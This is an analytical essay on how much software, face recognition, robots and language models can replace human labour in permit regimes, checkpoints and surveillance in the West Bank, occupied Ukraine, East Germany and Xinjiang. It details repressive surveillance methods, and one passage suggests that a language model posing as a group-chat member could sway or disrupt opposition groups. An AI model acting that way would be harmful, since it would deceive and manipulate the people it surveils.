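In other cases the computer correctly applies a bad rule, and faster software would only block the wrong people sooner. In August 2016 Israel's defence minister ordered the cancellation of entry permits held by relatives of Palestinian attackers. Hass's *The Sacred Task of Preventing Palestinians From Reaching Work* describes how officials blocked sometimes hundreds of people from the same clan, some of whom shared only a surname with the attacker. Each liaison office applied the order in its own way,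 and at first there was no form for contesting it. Lawyers began petitioning in March 2018. When judges refused to allow further delay, the state restored the petitioners' permits instead of defending the policy, and in October the attorney general cancelled the blocks on extended families.

People typically learn they are blocked when a soldier turns them back, and outsiders do much of the work of getting the block removed. A team of 15 MachsomWatch volunteers files requests, and a lawyer takes some of the refusals to court, where about 70 percent of the blocks are lifted. People with strong cases are probably more likely to sue, so that figure can't be applied to all blocks. Some blocks are plainly technical errors. The police computer had blocked two men of about 65 until 2099 because they were accused of throwing stones when they were 15.

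The state told the High Court in 2024 that it knew of no petition against an individual refusal of a seam-zone business permit, and took this as a sign that its policy was reasonable. But going to court costs money. One man from Hebron sold his refrigerator and borrowed from his brother to pay a lawyer 2,300 shekels, and Shin Bet dropped the block before the case was heard. Petitions can also fail, as in January 2026, when the High Court rejected HaMoked's petition for the farmers and accepted the state's argument that the restrictions were still crucial for security.

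### Services and local officials

The rest of an occupier's administrative work is mostly done away from a computer. *Russia is quietly expelling anyone in occupied Luhansk* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that about 900 km of water pipe needs urgent replacement in occupied Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine, and that hundreds of thousands of people there go without drinking water for part of each week. These figures come from the exiled Ukrainian regional administration, which has no reason to understate the problems. The Russian repair plan runs to 2030 and possibly 2035. Software can log burst pipes and schedule repairs, but crews still have to dig up the streets to replace the pipes.

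An occupier also relies on local officials. Palestinian officials forward permit applications to the Israelis, and in 2024 the Israeli state conceded that some might not have reached its staff. Jerusalem Story's *Israel Alters Legal Status of Palestinians in Three Jerusalem-Area Villages* reports that the municipality in Beit Iksa had to arrange with the army before a resident's parents-in-law could visit. Such officials can delay, plead for exceptions or stop cooperating, and an occupier has to offer them something. In 2007 Israel agreed to consider up to 50,000 family reunification requests as a political gesture to the Palestinian Authority, and it processed about 33,000 before it stopped in 2009. Even if a computer program had processed the files, people would still have had to settle what Israel would get in return.

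An occupier that replaced these go-betweens would have more work to do. In February 2026 Israel's security cabinet extended Israeli authority over planning and administration in areas run by the Palestinian Authority, according to International IDEA's *Israel* (2026). Israeli staff will presumably have to do more of the work there.

The table gives a rough division of the work, assuming language models as good as those of late 2026.

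| Step | Software can | People still |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | merge lists, flag gaps and duplicates | visit homes, decide who counts as a resident |
| Classifying | apply age limits and quotas, match names | judge need, weigh secret intelligence |
| Issuing and refusing | take forms, translate, answer queries, send routine refusals | inspect businesses, decide unusual cases |
| Appeals | compare refusals with the rules, draft replies | decide contested cases, argue in court |
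| Services | log faults, schedule crews | repair water and power lines |
| Local leaders | pass on messages, keep records | bargain, persuade, recruit collaborators |

### Russian passports in occupied Ukraine

Russia uses its own citizenship as a permit in occupied Ukraine. In March 2025 Vladimir Putin ordered Ukrainians there to take Russian passports or leave by 10 September. After the deadline, according to Meduza's *I took a Russian passport to live* (2025), officials made it impossible for people without one to see a doctor, send their children to school, get a job or collect a pension. Their property is also at risk. DW reports that a Russian official counted around 550,000 "ownerless" properties, and that owners without a Russian passport can hardly get theirs off the list.

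The number of people who have complied is uncertain, because both governments have a stake in the figure. The Moscow Times' *Russia Finishes Issuing Passports in Occupied Ukrainian Regions, Putin Says* (2025) cites the Russian interior minister's total of 3.5 million passports. A year earlier, *Moscow demands full passportization of TOT population by 2026*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, had put uptake below 50 percent after two years. A Ukrainian regional deputy quoted in *Russia's Forced Passport Scheme* thinks occupation officials inflated an earlier figure to please Moscow and secure more funding. If he is right, software in Moscow would struggle to detect the false data in the register, because the officials who supply the data are falsifying it.

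Putting the procedure online has not removed the queues either. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Using Passportization to Russify Ukraine's Occupied Territories* reports that occupation authorities urged people to register through a website, but thousands stood in line at service centres because many areas lack stable internet.

### Does a permit system replace force?

A good register can reduce the number of soldiers an occupier needs when an office controls what people want. South Africa prosecuted 243,437 Africans in 1967/8 for failing to produce a poll tax receipt. By 1978/9 the number had fallen to 23,402, which Savage attributes to collecting the tax straight from wages. This made police checks for receipts largely unnecessary. A Russian pension office can likewise stop a payment without using force, and a computer could do it alone.

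A permit to be somewhere works differently, because people can go there without it. South Africa's pass laws controlled where Africans could live and work, and from 1952 required African men over 16 to carry a "reference book" with their personal details and employment history. To enforce these laws, the state prosecuted more than 17 million people between 1916 and 1982. Prosecutions peaked in 1967/8 at 693,661, or about 1,900 a day.

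Better records would have prevented some of the arrests. From 1972 the police took people arrested under the pass laws to "aid centres", where officials looked up their cases. In 1975 the officials decided not to prosecute 121,314 of 221,537 people, some of whom had left a valid book at home. Savage warns that officials had agreed in 1974 to "colour" these centres' court statistics, so the exact share is doubtful. Still, an officer with a handheld terminal could have cleared people with valid books on the spot. The officer would still have had to stop them first, and to arrest people whose papers were invalid.

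The same limit applies in the West Bank, even with modern equipment. Hass writes that while the surname blocks were in force, workers who avoided the checkpoints and their permit readers could keep working in Israel because their employers' permits remained valid. After October 2023 Israel revoked or suspended most entry permits, and many people crossed without one. Associated Press (2026) reports a Palestinian union federation's count of about 50 workers killed by Israeli fire and more than 38,000 arrested since then. *Humanitarian Situation Update 358* (2026), from the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), counts only people trying to cross the barrier and documents 17 killed and 262 injured.

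Cancelling permits is easier to automate than enforcing the cancellation. In October 2026 the authorities announced that they would bar Palestinian workers from Israeli communities for two days around the election, according to Israel National News' *Israel to restrict Palestinian Arab workers' entry, close land crossings* (2026). A computer can apply such an order to every permit at once, but somebody has to turn back the workers who come anyway. Alfajer TV's *مشروع “قانون اسرائيلي” يمنع منح تصاريح عمل لعمال الضفة وغزة* (2026) describes a bill that would stop Israel from issuing work permits altogether. Clerks would then have fewer applications to process, but soldiers would probably have to make more arrests.

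Even in Ukraine, withholding services has not been enough to make everyone take a Russian passport. Russian forces stopped people without one at checkpoints and raided them, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, and by April 2026 they were expelling selected passport refusers from Luhansk.

Physical barriers can do part of the enforcing. OCHA's *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026) counts 925 obstacles to movement, including earth mounds, trenches and 232 road gates, many of which need no guard while they are shut. But an earth mound blocks everyone, with or without a permit. To let some people through and stop others, Israel also keeps 89 checkpoints staffed around the clock. Even one soldier at each would require 267 eight-hour shifts a day.

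## Running checkpoints and stopping people in the street

A soldier at one of Israel's round-the-clock checkpoints in the West Bank must stop people, identify them and decide whether they may pass. He may search them before he lets them go or holds them, and he has to deal with anyone who refuses or attacks him. Machines now do much of the identifying and show the soldier a colour that settles most decisions, but they do far less of the stopping, searching and holding, or of dealing with people who resist.

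### Making people halt

A barrier can stop people with little help from a soldier. Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli army veterans that opposes the occupation, published an interview with a soldier who had worked at a checkpoint in Hebron. He said that anyone who ignored him and walked on got stuck at the turnstile and had to come back. A closed road gate stops cars in the same way.

Turnstiles and gates work only where people can't easily go round them. In 2025 Israeli forces also set up about 15 temporary "flying" checkpoints a week on West Bank roads, according to OCHA, and foot patrols stop people in the street. At these stops, drivers and pedestrians halt because armed soldiers tell them to.

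### Identifying people who want to pass

Qalandiya, between Ramallah and Jerusalem, is one of the main crossings for Palestinians who work in Israel. Workers used to get up in the middle of the night and queue there for up to two hours. Israel Hayom's *Israel invests in high-tech upgrades at West Bank crossings*, a news agency report from July 2019, describes the crossing after Israel's Defence Ministry had spent more than $85 million on it and several others. A worker walked through a metal detector, put his bag through a scanner, then placed his magnetic card on a reader and faced a camera. If his face matched the card, a turnstile opened. Getting through took about ten minutes, even in the morning rush.

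In *Israel Uses Controversial Technology To Screen Palestinians In The West Bank*, the radio reporter Estrin interviewed a construction worker who preferred these "Speed Gates" to individual checks by soldiers. The gates probably also saved the army work. About 8,000 people a day crossed at Qalandiya, so if a soldier needed 30 seconds to check each identity, the gates replaced about 67 hours of work a day, or about eight shifts.

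The gates' supplier, AnyVision, compared them to systems at airports. An automatic passport gate works because the traveller wants to get through. He takes off his sunglasses, stands on the right spot and tries again if the gate stays shut. If it still doesn't open, he goes to a border officer stationed there for such cases. A Palestinian with a work permit has similar reasons to cooperate. "If I want to work here, I have to follow the rules," a 62-year-old at Qalandiya said of handing over his biometric data.

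Matching faces is also easier at airport gates and Speed Gates, because the card or passport identifies the person and the software only has to check his face against one photograph. The army's cameras in Hebron have the harder task of finding a stranger's face in a large database.

### Blue Wolf and Red Wolf

Israel fully controls a part of Hebron called H2, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live. Soldiers on patrol there use Blue Wolf, a phone app that recognises faces, and soldiers at checkpoints use a similar system called Red Wolf. The Washington Post (2021) interviewed former soldiers and reported that Blue Wolf uses a reduced version of Wolf Pack, a database that profiles nearly every Palestinian in the West Bank. The profiles include photographs, family history and a security rating.

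Both systems show the soldier a colour, but yellow and red call for different actions on the street and at a checkpoint.

| Colour | Blue Wolf, on patrol | Red Wolf, at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Green | let the person go | do a security check, then open the turnstile |
| Yellow | detain the person | telephone the liaison office, because the system has not identified the person |
| Red | arrest the person immediately | lock the turnstile and call someone to make the arrest |

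With the Blue Wolf app, a soldier who stops someone can look the person up at once instead of telephoning an operator, which saves time for both the soldier and the operator. Previously, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), the soldier had to ring a "war room", where an operator looked the person up in Wolf Pack. Soldiers often held people for a very long time while waiting for the answer.

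With Red Wolf, soldiers can also sometimes skip looking at an identity card. In the Breaking the Silence interview, the soldier said that about ten cameras photographed people on their way in. If the system recognized a face, the screen turned green before the person showed a card. Otherwise the soldier entered the identity number himself. After a green signal, he did whatever security check he wanted and pressed a button to release the turnstile.

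So software identified the person and recommended a decision, but a soldier carried it out. Amnesty International warns that the system could decide who passes without human intervention, partly because five people told its researchers they suspected this. The interview suggests otherwise for at least one checkpoint. But if soldiers always follow the colour, residents may hardly notice the difference. In Amnesty International's *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, a resident called Eyad says soldiers can tell you your name is not in the database and then not let you through to your own house.

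#### How soldiers enrol unknown faces

People have to train these facial recognition systems. At a checkpoint, the soldier opens a photograph from the cameras and attaches the person's identity number to it. After enough of these matches, Red Wolf recognises the person without help. The soldier's battalion held a competition to see who could enter the most new names.

Patrols enrol people in the street. Another soldier, who served in Hebron in 2020, told Breaking the Silence that he was ordered to collect ten faces. He would wish someone good morning, ask for an identity card, enter its number and photograph the card and then the person. Other units had higher targets. OECD's *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022) gives a quota of at least 50 people per shift. One former soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to take at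 least 1,500 photographs a week, which would be about 30 shifts at that quota. The units that took the most could win prizes such as a night off.

The soldiers disagree about whether people resisted. The soldier with the target of ten said nobody had ever refused, but he photographed mainly young men and took only identity cards from women. A soldier interviewed by The Washington Post said elderly people, especially women, often resisted, and that he found it traumatic to force them.

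Enrolling people this way takes extra time, which the army recovers only if it checks the same people again. If a photograph takes two minutes and each later recognition saves half a minute, the soldiers recover the time after four more checks. Someone who passes a checkpoint every day will be checked that often within a week, but someone photographed once in the street may never be. Saving time may not have been the main aim, though. The soldier who collected ten faces thought the army wanted people in its system "for control", and his unit looked up photographs in Blue Wolf before arrests to know whom to look for.

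#### Amnesty's evidence and the army's reply

Amnesty International concluded that face recognition helps Israel restrict Palestinians' movement and maintain a system of apartheid, an accusation Israel denies. It points out that Palestinians are the only residents of H2 who have to use these checkpoints, and that the databases contain only Palestinians.

Its researchers visited Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022 and interviewed 21 people, seven of them in Hebron. They also used soldiers' testimonies from Breaking the Silence and verified 39 videos from East Jerusalem, 15 of which showed detentions where Israeli forces appeared to have used surveillance technology. They surveyed the cameras in Hebron less thoroughly than those in East Jerusalem because they feared for their safety.

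The details of how Red Wolf works come mainly from one soldier, although Amnesty says two others independently confirmed his account. The New Israel Fund published what is evidently another translation of the same interview, so it does not add a witness. Residents told Amnesty they first encountered the system in 2022, but it may be older, because the soldier who served in Hebron in 2020 mentioned it by name.

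Amnesty chose not to speak to Israeli officials during the research because it feared leaks and risks to its staff. It wrote to the Israeli state in April 2023 and had received no answer by the time it published. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that the army then said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" and makes significant efforts to limit the harm to Palestinians' routine. The army declined to discuss face recognition, so it neither confirmed nor contradicted the soldiers' descriptions.

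#### Changes since 2023

Israel has since extended its use of face recognition. The New Arab (2024) reported that by August 2024 permit holders had to scan their cards and faces when returning to the West Bank as well as when leaving it. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, notes that the army has also used face recognition at checkpoints in Gaza.

In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported on leaked documents about a much larger collection of faces. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, summarises the report's finding that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to analyse them with the company's face-recognition tool. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents do not show that the tool led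 to any particular arrest. They also do not show what confidence level was required for a match or whether a person reviewed the results.

### Sorting out false alarms

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly everyone who crosses is innocent. Suppose 10,000 people cross each day and five of them are wanted. Suppose also that the cameras detect 90 percent of wanted people and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the others. On average, they would raise 4.5 correct alarms a day (5 × 0.9) and about ten false ones (9,995 × 0.001). About 70 percent of the alarms would be false, and a person would have to find out which.

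These rates are invented, because the Israeli army does not comment on how accurate its systems are. The result depends heavily on them.

| False-alarm rate | Wanted people who come | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 1% | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The false-alarm rate itself depends on how many people the army is looking for. Let f be the chance that the software confuses two particular people and N the number of people on the wanted list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent traveller sets off an alarm is:

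1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f

If f is one in a million and the list has 1,000 people, this gives the 0.1 percent used above. If the army extended the list to 10,000 people without improving the software, the rate would rise to about 1 percent, or 100 false alarms a day.

The case with no wanted people is realistic. The soldier at the Hebron checkpoint had never seen a red signal, and he explained that Palestinians "are not idiots" and that there are other ways through. But he had not seen a false red signal either, perhaps because few people passed during his shifts or because the system made fewer than one error in a thousand. Entering the identity number would also have exposed some wrong matches.

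If each alarm occupies two soldiers for 15 minutes, 14.5 alarms a day take about seven hours of staff time, compared with 83 hours to check 10,000 identities by hand at 30 seconds each. But an alarm can come at any moment, so two soldiers have to be close by whenever the checkpoint is open. A checkpoint that is open around the clock therefore needs 48 hours of staff time a day to cover those seven hours of work.

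A false alarm may do far more harm to the person who set it off. Akram-Boshar cites *The New York Times*, which reported in 2024 that Israel's face-recognition programme in Gaza had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants.

### Searching people, bags and vehicles

The machines at Qalandiya help with a search but do not complete it. A metal detector reacts to a belt buckle as well as to a knife, so somebody has to pat the worker down or ask him to empty his pockets. A baggage scanner probably saves more time because it shows the outlines of objects in a closed bag, but a person still has to open the bag if an outline looks suspicious.

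Automation has got further in identifying vehicles than in searching them. A former soldier told The Washington Post that checkpoint cameras in Hebron could recognise a car and match it with its owner even if the army had not registered the number plate. To search a car, a soldier has to open the boot, move whatever is in it and look under the seats. Robots in late 2026 could open a door or a drawer, but many still did badly at packing and unpacking mixed objects.

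Someone also has to decide whether a search can wait. In 2025 the World Health Organization documented 196 attacks on health care in the West Bank that involved obstructed access, a category that includes checkpoint delays and searches of medical staff. A better scanner could shorten an ambulance search, but an officer would still have to weigh the risk of a hidden weapon against the patient's condition.

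### Holding people and dealing with refusal

A locked turnstile can hold a person for a few minutes. After a red signal, the soldier in Hebron was supposed to lock the turnstile and call others to take the person away. A patrol that gets a red signal in the street has no turnstile, so the soldiers have to hold the person themselves.

Faster identification can create more physical work. A Palestinian activist told Amnesty International that he was guiding a tour of Hebron in June 2022 when a soldier talked to the group and then scanned his face with a phone. He said the soldier then detained him, bound his hands with plastic cuffs, took him to an abandoned house and threatened to kill him.

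Soldiers occasionally threaten people because they can't identify them. According to testimonies in *Automated Apartheid*, soldiers at a junction in the West Bank pointed their weapons at Palestinians because none of the soldiers had a phone with Blue Wolf. So the app may prevent some confrontations, even though it leads to others, like the one with the activist.

When someone resists a check, soldiers restrain them by hand. In Breaking the Silence's *If they resist even a bit, then you pin them*, a soldier who checked everybody entering H2 through one checkpoint in 2014 describes pushing people against a wall if they resisted. Red Wolf would have identified those people faster, and a remote-controlled weapon at the barrier might stop an attacker, but neither can physically restrain anyone.

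### Robots that patrol and warn

Police and security firms have also put robots on the street, mostly to watch people and talk to them. The largest deployment with published figures is in Hangzhou, China, where the company SUPCON has stationed 15 traffic robots at intersections since May 2026. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a wheeled robot, 1.88 metres tall, that copies traffic police arm signals in time with the lights. It issues a warning when its cameras and radar detect a cyclist without a helmet or a car over the stop line.

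SUPCON says the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, while police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. If so, this is supervised autonomy in routine use. By August the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings, roughly 100 per robot per day, and SUPCON says monthly cases of helmetless riding and of cars crossing stop lines fell by more than 40 percent. Reuters could not verify any of this, and the Hangzhou police did not reply to its questions.

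Warnings are easy to automate because a wrong one does little harm. SUPCON puts the robots' accuracy at over 95 percent. If that means up to one warning in 20 was wrong, they may have warned as many as 8,500 people by mistake, most of whom presumably rode on. That error rate would be intolerable for arrests, which the robots have no power to make. They also can't stop a cyclist who ignores them.

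The humanoid robots that patrolled the Hangzhou Marathon in November did similar work. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they followed preset routes, gave traffic signals and warned people who crossed the road. Their maker, DEEP Robotics, presents them as a way to reduce officers' repetitive work.

#### Why American customers gave up their robots

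The news outlet Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Most of the cancelled contracts were with Knightscope, a Californian company whose wheeled robots patrol with cameras.

Some of the robots could not do the job. San Antonio's airport tested one for a month in 2024 and found that it struggled to scan badges and navigate, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. The airport turned down a one-year lease for $21,000, about half an American security guard's annual pay, so the price was probably not the main obstacle. New York tried another robot in a subway station. According to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*, it had a top speed of 3 miles per hour and could not climb stairs,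 which must have limited its use in a station with many staircases.

A robot patrolled a parking garage in Dublin, Ohio, for less than ten months and never spotted an incident that needed a police response, Futurism reports. According to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*, the city recorded that the robot had led to no arrests, criminal cases or tickets. The city collected no other measure of its performance, so nobody can tell whether the robot's presence kept thieves away.

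Other programmes ended for reasons largely unrelated to how well the robots worked. Salem, Oregon, ran out of money for the three robots in its downtown garage. New York's police returned a four-legged robot in 2021 after a public outcry about surveillance. The survey shows that few customers found security robots hard to do without, but it does not prove that most of the robots fail.

People also tend to ignore a robot's orders once they learn that it can't enforce them. In Tempe, Arizona, a robot told an onlooker to "leave the premises", and a video of the man outwitting it went viral. He kept visiting, and after a while the robots no longer called him a trespasser but just stopped, looked at him and drove on slowly. A human guard without police powers has a similar problem, but he can stand in the way, argue or walk the person to the exit.

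Knightscope now relies more on people. In 2026 it bought a company that supplies human guards, and it describes a service in which machines watch, a human supervisor decides whether to escalate, and licensed guards respond on site.

### How much labour the machines have saved

The Israeli army has said on its website that its network of cameras and sensors in Hebron allows soldiers to respond to incidents and identify people faster and at lower cost. The network may well save time on each check, but there is no sign that it has let the army leave its checkpoints unstaffed. Amnesty International cites a UN count of 21 permanently staffed checkpoints in H2 in 2019, six of which had turnstiles, metal detectors and face recognition. In its April 2026 fact sheet, OCHA counts 34 there as of December 2025, out of 89 in the whole West Bank.

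That comparison has limits. Israel tightened access to H2 after October 2023, so it might have needed more staffed checkpoints without the cameras. OCHA also does not count the soldiers at each checkpoint, so face recognition could have allowed the army to withdraw one soldier from every round-the-clock checkpoint without changing the number of staffed checkpoints. To withdraw the rest, the army would need machines that search, hold and restrain people.

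Closed gates and part-time checkpoints probably reduce the number of soldiers needed more than cameras do. Of the 925 obstacles in the fact sheet, 218 are checkpoints that soldiers staff only part of the time, and 152 of these have gates. Of the 232 road gates, 159 are frequently closed. OCHA recorded soldiers staffing part-time checkpoints about 620 times in 2025, or fewer than three times per checkpoint on average. It surely missed some occasions, but most of these checkpoints evidently need no soldiers most of the time.

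Israel has come to rely on such gates. Twenty years ago, checkpoints and road gates made up 15 percent of the obstacles, and most of the rest were earth mounds and roadblocks. By December 2025, checkpoints and gates made up nearly 60 percent, and Israel had installed more than 120 road gates that year. A gate is more flexible than an earth mound because a soldier can open it in the morning and shut it after an attack. The total kept rising and reached 942 obstacles by September 2026, according to Middle East Monitor's *UN says Israel’s 942 checkpoints, barriers in occupied West Bank* (2026).

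The army has also passed some checking to other people. Private security companies operate a growing number of West Bank checkpoints. Volunteers at the entrances to Israeli settlements can use an app called White Wolf to scan the identity cards of Palestinians arriving for work. The volunteers have no authority to detain anyone.

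## Finding out who resists: informants and AI surveillance

A checkpoint camera can pick out a wanted person only if someone has put that person on a list. To draw up the list, a state has to detect opposition, learn what its opponents intend, identify the people involved and verify its suspicions before it acts. Informants, who secretly report on others to the authorities, can help with every step. Cameras, phone intercepts and language models now do much of the detecting and identifying, but officials often still have to verify suspicions in person.

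### Information that residents can withhold

Suppose soldiers learn that someone in a village of 500 people is hiding weapons. They can punish the whole village or look for the person responsible. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* that an armed group needs detailed information to use violence selectively, and that the most effective way to get it is to ask individuals. He says this is why people denounce each other in nearly every civil war. The armed group tries to deter residents from helping its rival, and each resident decides whether to inform. A resident may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of revenge, or may name an innocent man because of an old quarrel over land.

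Kalyvas writes in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that punishing a whole village takes far fewer resources than identifying the people who resist, and that armed groups are more likely to punish whole villages where they have little information. Most of these groups eventually switch to selective violence.

Kalyvas allows for wars in which armed groups don't need denunciations because they can learn what they want to know from people's visible identities. Phones may make denunciations unnecessary in many more places. A man who would never inform on his cousin still carries a phone that shows they spent Friday evening in the same building. The authorities can learn that without his help, but they can't tell from the phone records whether the cousins were planning a protest or watching football.

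### What informants hear and do

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, built one of the densest informant networks in history. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that in the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informants, or 0.5 and 0.84 percent of the population. The informants kept their ordinary jobs and regularly met a Stasi officer in secret. Officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned down volunteers. Some informants agreed out of conviction and others for personal benefits, and the Stasi rarely forced anyone.

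An informant can hear things that people wouldn't say on the telephone. He may know the speaker well enough to tell a boast from a plan, and he can ask what she meant. He can also influence the group he reports on. The Stasi liked to discredit people by spreading distorted stories that were partly true, and a friend or colleague was well placed to pass them on. An informant in an opposition group can argue for the wrong date, start a quarrel or talk the others out of a march. A microphone can't do any of this, but a language model posing as a member of a group chat might.

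Spying by friends and colleagues also does lasting damage. Lichter and colleagues estimated this damage by comparing counties on either side of East Germany's district borders. The central government ran all districts in the same way, but each Stasi district office chose its own methods, so neighbouring counties could have very different numbers of informants. The share of residents who actively spied ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent across counties. The researchers followed survey respondents for two decades after 1990, according to where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. A one standard deviation increase in the share of informants (0.14 percentage points) reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations and monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

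The comparison assumes that counties on either side of a border were otherwise alike. The regime had drawn the borders in 1952 partly around industries such as mining and textiles, so the researchers adjusted for the share of people who worked in those industries.

The study does not measure how many opponents the informants exposed. Even with such a network, the commanders in Leipzig underestimated the size of the October 1989 march. Informants could report who had attended an opposition meeting, but many of the marchers probably decided to march only that week.

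### How many people China uses to watch others

China has about as many informants, relative to its population, as East Germany had. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), the political scientist puts their number at 9.8 to 15.4 million, or 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, not counting specialised informants who work for the police. He bases this rough estimate on local government yearbooks. Most of these informants are unpaid.

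China's secret police can stay small because universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies do much of the watching. Pei estimates in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the police's domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. China would need 8.4 million to match the Stasi's ratio of officers to residents.

Pei estimates that the authorities have blacklisted between 7.3 and 12.7 million people under two surveillance programmes. Local officials and informants have to check where these people are, and around politically sensitive dates the authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Doing this for only 1% of those listed would take between 365,000 and 635,000 watchers, in a country with about 2 million uniformed police.

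Pei concludes that the system depends mainly on labour and organisation. He argues that technology has blind spots because people can wear a mask or leave their phones at home. But his sources may lead him to underrate technology, because the yearbooks report what local officials did and the technical details are secret. He also finished his book before the police had today's language models.

### What machines can remember and read

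Machines can monitor far more people than informants can, and can store everything they record. From 2022 Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians made each day, according to The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'*. An officer who becomes interested in someone can presumably listen to calls from before anyone suspected that person, whereas an informant would remember only what seemed important at the time.

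However, the unit depended on its supplier, much as a ruler depends on his militiamen. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reports that Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of the technology in September 2025.

Recordings are useful only if someone can find the few that matter. Suppose the unit stores three million two-minute calls a day. Listening to them all would take 100,000 hours, or 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. A language model can read the transcripts at a tiny fraction of the cost.

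In March 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was building its own large language model. The unit was training it on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations, because existing models could not process spoken dialects. The officer who led the project said in a lecture that when ChatGPT came out, his colleagues thought they would "replace all intelligence officers with [AI] agents". The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had begun to use it.

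The army was already using smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and pick out people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders in the West Bank could read the results without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's translators. The models evidently saved translators' time, but intelligence sources said the models also led to many more arrests, because commanders could choose suspects from growing lists. One source spoke of "a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

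The sources were anonymous and gave no totals, and arrests would probably have risen after October 2023 in any case. The army did not answer specific questions, but told +972 Magazine that professionals oversee its tools to make the information as accurate as possible.

Language models may also pick up hints that a keyword search would miss. In The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, a director at iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company that sells police software, claims the software can infer whether someone is talking about a crime indirectly.

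Location data are worse evidence of what people intend. According to *Secret report reveals Turkish police and intelligence have unrestricted access*, from the advocacy group Stockholm Center for Freedom, Turkish police have asked detainees why they stayed in the same hotel as another suspect, or why their phones once connected to the same mast. An informant who knew both people could have told the police whether they had ever met.

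### How an app sent officials to people's doors

In Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, the police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and electricity meters. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the security company Cure53 reverse-engineered the app that sent officials the system's instructions. The researchers did not log in or connect to the central servers, so they learned what the instructions were but not exactly how the system picked people. Much of the system seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating anyone driving a car registered in someone else's name.

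The app sent officials on "investigative missions". They had to find the person under investigation or a relative, ask a set of questions, enter the answers and sometimes search a phone. The app also listed 36 types of people who required special attention, including those who used an abnormal amount of electricity, seldom used their front door or had stopped using a smartphone. Officials could therefore visit someone for going offline to avoid surveillance.

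From 2014 the authorities also sent 200,000 officials to visit homes regularly. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region, so that is one official for every 65 of them, whereas the Stasi had one employee for about every 200 East Germans. The comparison is rough, because the Xinjiang officials came from other government jobs and may not all have served at the same time. The visits began before the app existed, but the app evidently did not replace them, and officials used the visits to collect data for it.

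ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, obtained police bulletins that describe what happened to the people IJOP selected. In one week of June 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials put 15,683 of them in internment camps and formally arrested 706, about two-thirds of the list in total. Officials could not find some of the rest, and others had died, but someone else was still using their identity cards. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated and described the camps as training centres.

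If two officials had spent two hours on each name, the list would have taken about 98,000 hours of work, or one 40-hour week for about 2,400 people. The 200,000 officials could have managed that, so it was presumably their other tasks that wore them out. They also had to respond to many smaller irregularities and collect data on "everyone in every household".

As a result, officials stopped checking properly. In Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), one of them says they could never have finished the verification tasks if they had taken them all seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they went to his home and asked whether he had been working in the fields. If he said yes, they reported that everything was fine.

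The same official said arrest quotas led officials to detain drunkards and people who argued in the neighbourhood, and to accuse them of extremism. This is one person's account, but a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees also suggests that officials had little interest in clearing people. The list gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason for detaining one woman, who had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

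### Protest, spending and trust

Surveillance technology seems to reduce protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese authorities bought more face-recognition technology after local unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. They used records of 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. The records of unrest come from a database of news reports, so tighter censorship could look like fewer protests. Cameras also work best against public protest, and a drop in protest doesn't show whether the police needed fewer informants.

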